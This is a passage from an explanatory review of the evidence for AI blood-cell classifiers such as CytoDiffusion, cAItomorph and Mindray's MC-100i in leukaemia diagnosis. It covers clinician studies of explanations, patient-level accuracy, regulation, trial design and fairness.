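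Even a faithful heat map may not improve a haematologist's decisions. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) argues that only studies with medical professionals can show whether an explanation is useful, and the CytoDiffusion article reports no such study of its heat maps.

Results from other fields are discouraging. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of models that explain a prediction by comparing an image with learned examples, found only one study that tested such explanations with clinicians. In that study, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 days when they saw the model's predictions. Adding the explanations did not significantly reduce the error further, and some clinicians did worse with them. The explanations also made the clinicians more confident, which could be harmful when the model is wrong.

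Heat maps did poorly in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), in which seven radiologists assessed maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. The radiologists complained of "very broad and generic" highlights and of maps that marked the wrong areas. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

CytoDiffusion's maps might do better, because they compare two named cell types and, in the published examples, highlight features that haematologists already use. To find out, the team could have haematologists classify difficult cells first without help, then with the model's answer, and finally with the heat map as well. The test should include cells that the model gets wrong, to show whether the map helps haematologists notice the mistake or makes the wrong answer more convincing.

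## Evidence from patients and working laboratories

Haematologists can rarely assess a patient from a single cell. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* reports experiments only on single images of cells that a machine had already located and photographed. The team did not combine the model's outputs into a result for each patient. Other groups have tested that step, and many laboratories already own machines that do part of the work.

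### From labelled cells to a decision about a patient

The process starts with flags from blood-counting machines. *Beyond Analytical Agreement*, which compares recent machines from two manufacturers, reports that their blast flags had a sensitivity of 82% to 88% and a specificity of 79% to 85%. Results vary with the patients as well as the machine. *Diagnostic accuracy of automated hematology analyzer abnormal flags for detecting hematological malignancies* reports that the same model of machine had a sensitivity of 83% on one group of samples and 46% on another. If no other rule triggers a review, even a perfect image classifier can't find the blasts in an unflagged sample.

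The next task is to find the cells on the smear. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted early screening of acute promyelocytic leukaemia in blood smears*, describe how Mindray's MC-100i imaging machine does this. It scans the smear through a low-magnification lens, locates the area where the cells lie in a single even layer, and records the positions of the white cells. It then photographs each white cell through a stronger lens.

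The machine also has to examine enough cells, which is hardest when the blood contains few white ones. *Advantages of AI-based whole blood film scanning for blast detection* covers 157 such samples, 17 of which contained blasts under the microscope. The blood-counting machine flagged eight of the 17 and raised 37 false alarms. Cygnus, an imaging machine, identified nine samples as containing blasts when it examined 200 white cells per sample. Scanning the whole smear gives a machine more chances to find a rare cell.

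The traditional way to turn the labelled cells into a result for the patient is to calculate the percentage of blasts and compare it with a threshold. *An AI-powered self-driving microscope for low-cost acute leukemia detection* tested this on 40 bone marrow slides from a hospital that had not supplied the training images. The software chose ten suitable regions per slide and counted at least 200 cells. All 20 slides from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia had a higher percentage of blasts than any of the 20 normal slides. Separating the two groups perfectly requires an ideal threshold, though, and a laboratory would have to fix its threshold in advance.

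Another rule is to flag a patient if even one cell looks dangerous. Zhang and colleagues used it for acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL), which can quickly cause fatal bleeding but is usually curable if treatment starts at once. The MC-100i recognised only 62.8% of the abnormal promyelocytes that mark the disease, yet it flagged all 46 patients who had it. If its errors were independent, its chance of recognising at least one of n such cells would be:

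1 − (1 − 0.628)ⁿ

This gives 63% for one cell, 86% for two and 99% for five. A classifier that misses many cells can therefore still find nearly every patient if each has several of the relevant cells.

False alarms did not add up in the same way. The machine wrongly labelled 107 cells as abnormal promyelocytes. If those errors had been spread evenly over all 192 patients in the study, they would have led to false flags for about 60 of the 146 patients without APL. Only two were falsely flagged, so the errors must have been concentrated in a few patients. Researchers therefore have to test a system on patients, because they can't work out its performance on patients from its performance on cells.

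A third approach is to let a model learn from whole patients how to combine the cells.

### Predicting blood cancers in a Munich laboratory

Dasdelen, Kukuljan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based hematological malignancy prediction from peripheral blood smears*, took this approach with their model, cAItomorph. They collected more than 3.2 million images of white cells from 6,115 patients and 495 healthy stem cell donors, whose smears the Munich Leukemia Laboratory had processed in 2021 and 2022. They grouped the laboratory's 168 diagnostic labels into eight classes. They left out patients who had already had chemotherapy, because they wanted a model for first diagnoses, and set aside unclear and borderline cases for a separate test. That left 1,634 people for training and 409 for the main test.

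The diagnoses came from bone marrow morphology, flow cytometry, and chromosome and DNA tests. This is the kind of outside standard that CytoData lacks.

The model works in three steps:

1. DinoBloom, the blood-cell encoder described earlier, turns each image into 768 numbers.
2. A transformer, a network that learns how much weight to give each item in a set, combines 500 cells into a single list of 512 numbers.
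3. A classifier converts that list into a probability for each of the eight classes.

During training, the model receives only the patient's diagnosis and must learn which cells are relevant to it. The team trained five versions and combined their predictions.

In the table, the numbers of correct results are calculated from the published sensitivities, and the figures for healthy donors from the overall accuracy.

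| Class | People tested | Correct | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute leukaemia | 46 | 34 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Myelodysplastic syndromes | 38 | 27 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Myeloproliferative neoplasms (too many mature blood cells) | 48 | 41 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Overlap of the previous two | 22 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Lymphoma, including chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | 57 | 23 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
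| Plasma cell neoplasms, such as multiple myeloma | 57 | 44 | 0.77 | Not stated |
| Reactive changes (no cancer) | 42 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Healthy donors | 99 | About 95 | About 0.96 | Over 0.74 |

The model's overall accuracy was 72%, and the correct class was among its top two for 87% of people. The healthy donors raised the overall accuracy; among the 310 patients, the model was right about 64% of the time. Its probabilities were well calibrated, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. It also did better than models that used only the counts of each cell type or the patient's age and sex, so the appearance of the cells must have added information.

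Many of the errors make medical sense. The model assigned nine of 37 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia to myelodysplastic syndromes, and the misclassified patients all had less than 20% myeloblasts in their blood. The two diseases overlap, and doctors often use a 20% threshold to separate them. The model also did much worse on lymphomas, which often grow in the lymph nodes and leave few traces in the blood, than on chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, which fills the blood with lymphocytes. It recognised 12 of 15 cases of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia.

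The result for plasma cell neoplasms surprised the researchers because these cancers usually can't be seen on a blood smear. The model may be able to detect them because they release large amounts of antibody protein, which can make red cells stack together and tint the background of the smear. It might also be responding to something specific to the laboratory. The model assigned 77 of 199 people with MGUS, a precursor condition, to the plasma cell neoplasm class, although most people with MGUS never develop cancer.

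#### Would it spare patients a bone marrow test?

Dasdelen and colleagues also added up the probabilities of all the malignant classes. If the total exceeds 0.5, cAItomorph recommends a bone marrow biopsy. Its sensitivity for malignancy was 0.94 and its specificity 0.83, with an AUC of 0.97. In numbers of people, this comes to roughly:

| | Malignancy | No malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy recommended | 252 | 24 |
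| No biopsy recommended | 16 | 117 |
| Total | 268 | 141 |

None of the 46 patients with acute leukaemia were among the 16 missed, but with so few cases, the result is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

The researchers report that cAItomorph could cut unnecessary marrow sampling by 35%. Under the laboratory's usual practice, 42 of the 310 patients who had a marrow sample (13.5%) had only reactive changes and no malignancy. Among the patients the model would send for a biopsy, 24 of 276 (8.7%) had no malignancy. But the model would not have sent about 34 of the patients for a biopsy, and 16 of those had a malignancy. Doctors might still have found some of these cancers through symptoms or other tests.

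The specificity of 0.83 would also be lower in practice, because 99 of the 141 people without a malignancy were healthy donors, who would never have had a biopsy. The model recognised nearly all of them, so most of its 24 false alarms must have come from the 42 patients with reactive changes. If all 24 did, its specificity among those patients was only 43%.

The low specificity matters more outside a specialist laboratory. In the Munich test, 86% of the patients had cancer. In a clinic where 10% did, only about 15% of the patients sent for a biopsy would have cancer, given a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 43%.

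An earlier version of the model offered a much smaller benefit, reducing the share of unnecessary marrow samples from 13.8% to 12%, according to CORDIS's *AI-based leukemia detection in routine diagnostic blood smear data*, a project report to the European Union.

#### Tests on other image collections

In a second collection, which covers four genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia and healthy donors, cAItomorph identified 121 of 129 patients as having acute leukaemia. The archive's name for the collection suggests it comes from the same Munich laboratory, so this result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

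A third collection of smears has a visibly different stain and comes only from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The model classified all of the patients as having a malignancy but only 76% as having acute leukaemia. A model that classified every smear as malignant would also have scored 100% on malignancy, so this test could not show whether the new stain made the model too likely to classify smears as malignant.

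Dasdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they used past cases from a single centre, had few patients with rare diseases and drew their healthy controls only from stem cell donors. They call for a multi-centre prospective study, which would enrol patients before anyone knows their outcomes.

They have also published their test set as *cAItomorph* (2026), with 201,560 images from the 409 people. The Cambridge-led team could run CytoDiffusion on it, count the blasts and unfamiliar cells in each smear, and compare the counts with the diagnoses. The run would take about four days on one processor. It would also be a demanding test of domain shift, because the images are only 144 pixels wide, less than half the width CytoDiffusion normally uses.

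### Leukaemia without visible blasts

*Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning for Hematologic Diagnosis from Peripheral Blood Smears* (Singi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar model, CAREMIL, on 1,017 smears from 573 patients. Of the patients, 307 had acute leukaemia, 95 had myelodysplastic syndromes, 41 had hairy cell leukaemia and 130 had normal reports. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The controls were patients whose doctors had ordered a marrow biopsy, so they are a harder comparison than healthy donors.

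Many models of this kind add up the cells' features, giving more weight to the cells that look most informative. CAREMIL also calculates the average and spread of the features across all the cells, so it can respond to a few striking blasts or to a slight change in the whole population. Its AUC for distinguishing disease from normal smears was 0.999 for acute leukaemia, 0.945 for hairy cell leukaemia and 0.891 for myelodysplastic syndromes.

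CAREMIL flagged 75% of leukaemia patients who had no blasts in their blood count. To investigate, Singi and colleagues built artificial patients by mixing blasts from people with leukaemia into cells from healthy people. When the mixture contained no blasts, the model classified all but one of these artificial patients as normal. In real patients it must therefore have been responding to something other than blasts, perhaps changes that the disease causes in the remaining cells.

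Treatment is another possible explanation. Of the four false alarms in the validation set, three came from patients with a history of leukaemia, and the fourth came from a patient who had recently received a drug that pushes immature cells into the blood. A model that has learned to detect the after-effects of chemotherapy would make the same mistakes.

One of those patients had marrow that looked normal, but a repeat biopsy three weeks later showed a relapse, with 80% blasts. Singi and colleagues suggest that CAREMIL may have detected the relapse early. That is possible, but a model that flags people with past leukaemia will sometimes, by chance, flag one who is about to relapse.

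Red cells can also show signs of disease. In *Computational analysis of peripheral blood smears detects disease-associated cytomorphologies* (2023), de Almeida, Gudgin and colleagues analysed white and red cells from more than 300 people. Large red cells together with neutrophils with too few nuclear lobes were typical of one genetic form of myelodysplastic syndrome. The findings also held at other centres and on other scanners. CytoDiffusion has no class for mature red cells, so a system built on it would need another component to analyse them.

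### Machines that already suggest labels

Many haematology laboratories use machines from CellaVision and Scopio, according to *Molecular Pathology, Artificial Intelligence, and New Technologies in Hematologic Diagnostics*. The machines show the cells on a screen in suggested groups, and staff confirm each label or move the cell to another group. CellaVision machines photograph selected cells, while Scopio's can scan the whole smear, including the thin edge.

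The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared machines from both companies for blood smears. It has also cleared Scopio's software for bone marrow smears, the first AI product of that kind. Clearance usually means that the FDA considers a device about as safe and effective as one already on the market. It doesn't mean that the device has been shown to improve patients' health.

In a recent prospective study of the MC-100i, Zhang and colleagues enrolled 192 people who came to the emergency department of a hospital in Guangzhou with bleeding. Of these, 46 had APL, 96 had other blood cancers and 50 had bleeding disorders with normal white cells. The machine examined about 200 white cells per smear, and experts then corrected its labels.

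CytoDiffusion recognised 94.9% of 10,807 blasts. It also wrongly labelled 540 other cells as blasts, but 465 of those were abnormal promyelocytes, which are themselves leukaemic. The most worrying errors among the abnormal promyelocytes it missed were the 519 it labelled as monocytes, because a monocyte would not alarm anyone. It labelled most of the others as other immature cells, which should still prompt a closer look.

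For patients, the sensitivity was 100% and the specificity 98.6%. The study's abstract reports a sensitivity of 95.8%, but that figure is the share of flagged patients who had acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL) (46 of 48), which depends on how common the disease is. If one patient in 1,000 had APL, only about one flagged patient in 15 would have it. The machine's class for abnormal promyelocytes is labelled for research use only. At least one of the study's authors works for Mindray.

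Without human correction, the machine underestimated the percentage of abnormal promyelocytes by about 20 points on average, and its figures correlated only weakly with the experts' counts under the microscope (0.47). After an expert corrected the labels, the correlation rose to 0.98.

*Evaluating AI in leukocyte classification* compared the same machine with 15 specialists on 19,174 cells, using three senior experts as the standard. The machine ranked second overall, with an accuracy of 95.97%, and fifth on abnormal cells, with 91.38%. When a cell was between two stages of development, the machine tended to classify it as the earlier stage, while the specialists tended to classify it as the later one. The machine's tendency is safer when looking for leukaemia, though it causes more false alarms. The specialists also used the rest of the smear to interpret odd cells, which the machine did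 not. CytoDiffusion has the same limitation because it classifies each image separately.

CytoDiffusion would have to improve on these machines. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* reports no comparison between CytoDiffusion's labels and theirs, even though CytoData's images come from a CellaVision machine.

### Has anyone used CytoDiffusion in a hospital?

No prospective trial, regulatory approval or routine use of CytoDiffusion appears to have been announced by December 2026. Private trials may exist, but all the published evidence comes from stored images. The University of Cambridge says researchers still need to make the system faster and test it across diverse patient populations.

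Regulatory requirements for CytoDiffusion would depend on how a laboratory used it. The FDA has a category for machines that locate blood cells so that an operator can identify each one. If CytoDiffusion only suggested labels for staff to confirm, a developer could probably seek clearance by comparing it with an existing machine. The Cambridge-led team also wants it to handle routine cases automatically, which goes beyond that category. For that use, a developer would probably have to apply to have it treated as a new kind of device and show that it is safe without staff checking every cell.

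In the European Union, software for diagnosing cancer from blood samples falls into class C, the second-highest of four risk classes for such tests. An independent body has to review evidence that the measurement is relevant to the disease, that the software performs the measurement reliably, and that the software works in patients. In Great Britain, the product would need a UKCA mark or a recognised CE mark, and the manufacturer would have to register it with the medicines and devices regulator.

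A research article can supply part of this evidence, but approval applies to a finished product with a fixed version and a stated purpose. CytoDiffusion is so far a method, with a separate model trained for each experiment.

### What a trial would have to measure

A sensible first stage would run the system alongside normal work without showing anyone its results. The Munich Leukemia Laboratory designed its BELUGA study this way. According to the laboratory's *BELUGA*, the AI results were to stay hidden for a year. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Better Leukemia Diagnostics Through AI (BELUGA)*, describes a plan to include 25,000 patients with a suspected blood disease and no earlier diagnosis. The study compares AI with the laboratory's standard methods on sensitivity, specificity, the most probable diagnosis and the time taken. It also examines how the AI's results would have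 changed the choice of further tests.

Pohlkamp, Nadarajah and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of a machine learning-based model into routine cytomorphological diagnostics*, reported on the first 1,586 samples. The AI classified about 500 cells per sample in 15 seconds, after a seven-minute scan. Specialists took five to ten minutes to count 100 to 200 cells. The researchers concluded that the AI "outperformed human experts", but they based this on speed and the number of cells, and gave no accuracy for the experts. Journal Onkologie lists the study's registered outcome measures as covering the year to July 2021. The registry still showed the study as recruiting after that, and DataLookout dates the record's latest change to December 2024.

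A trial of CytoDiffusion should above all count missed leukaemias. By the rule of three used earlier, the team would need to test about 300 patients with leukaemia, with none missed, to rule out a miss rate above 1%. The Florence laboratory found blasts in 555 smears in about five months, but some of those patients would not have had leukaemia and others probably had several smears. A single large hospital might therefore need a year or more to find 300 patients.

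The trial would also have to check patients whose blood the system classifies as normal. If only flagged patients have a marrow biopsy, researchers won't find the leukaemias the system missed and will overestimate its sensitivity. Giving everyone a biopsy would be unethical, but researchers could test blood from a random sample of unflagged patients by flow cytometry and follow the rest through their medical records for several months.

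Evaluations should separately count needless referrals and patients for whom the system gives no answer. *International testing and refinement of AI algorithms predicting acute leukemia subtypes* reports a test of a tool that uses routine laboratory results instead of images, on 6,206 leukaemia patients from 20 centres. When the tool gave predictions only above a confidence threshold, its AUC for acute myeloid leukaemia was 0.94, but 70.8% to 92.5% of patients, depending on the type of leukaemia, got no prediction. CytoDiffusion, which is meant to refer doubtful cases to people, could have the same problem in a new hospital, where more cells might be doubtful.

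Time savings are easy to overstate. Zhang and colleagues found that a technologist with three years' experience was faster with the MC-100i than an expert with a microscope. By their description, however, the machine classified 100 cells, while the people at the microscope counted 200. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of cells and include the time spent on scanning, corrections and any second opinion.

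Researchers could detect over-reliance only in a second stage, when staff can see the system's answers. They could randomly assign smears to be read with or without its help, then compare how often readers misclassified the cells it had got wrong. If readers with help made more mistakes on those cells, they were trusting the system too much. The experts in Guangzhou corrected their machine well, but they had at least 15 years' experience and knew they were taking part in a study. A tired junior doctor might accept more of a system's suggestions, and people tend to check less carefully once a system has been right for weeks.

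### Does it work equally well for everyone?

CytoData comes from one English hospital, and the article gives no results by age, sex or ethnic group. The team acknowledges that it has not tested fairness and suggests an untried way to address it with the generative model. Researchers could add a patient's group to the class label, so that the model learns, for example, what monocytes look like in older and younger people. They could then compare the two versions and generate extra images for groups with little data.

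Single cells may differ little between groups of people, since a neutrophil looks much the same in most healthy people. Inherited conditions such as sickle cell disease are an exception. They are much more common in some populations than in others, and they can put erythroblasts into the blood of people who don't have leukaemia.

The risk grows when a system is used to assess whole patients. Many healthy people of African descent have neutrophil counts below the usual reference range, and a model that treats a low count as a warning sign would lead to needless tests for more of them. Young children normally have more lymphocytes than adults. *International testing and refinement of AI algorithms predicting acute leukemia subtypes* describes a tool that was retrained for children, and in *A prospective study for the examination of peripheral blood smear samples*, Aktekin, Çöteli and colleagues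 (2025) set out to develop a classifier specifically for children's smears.

Checking for such differences takes many patients. Researchers need around 73 people with leukaemia in each group they compare to estimate a sensitivity of about 95% to within five percentage points. The Munich test set had 46 people with acute leukaemia in total.
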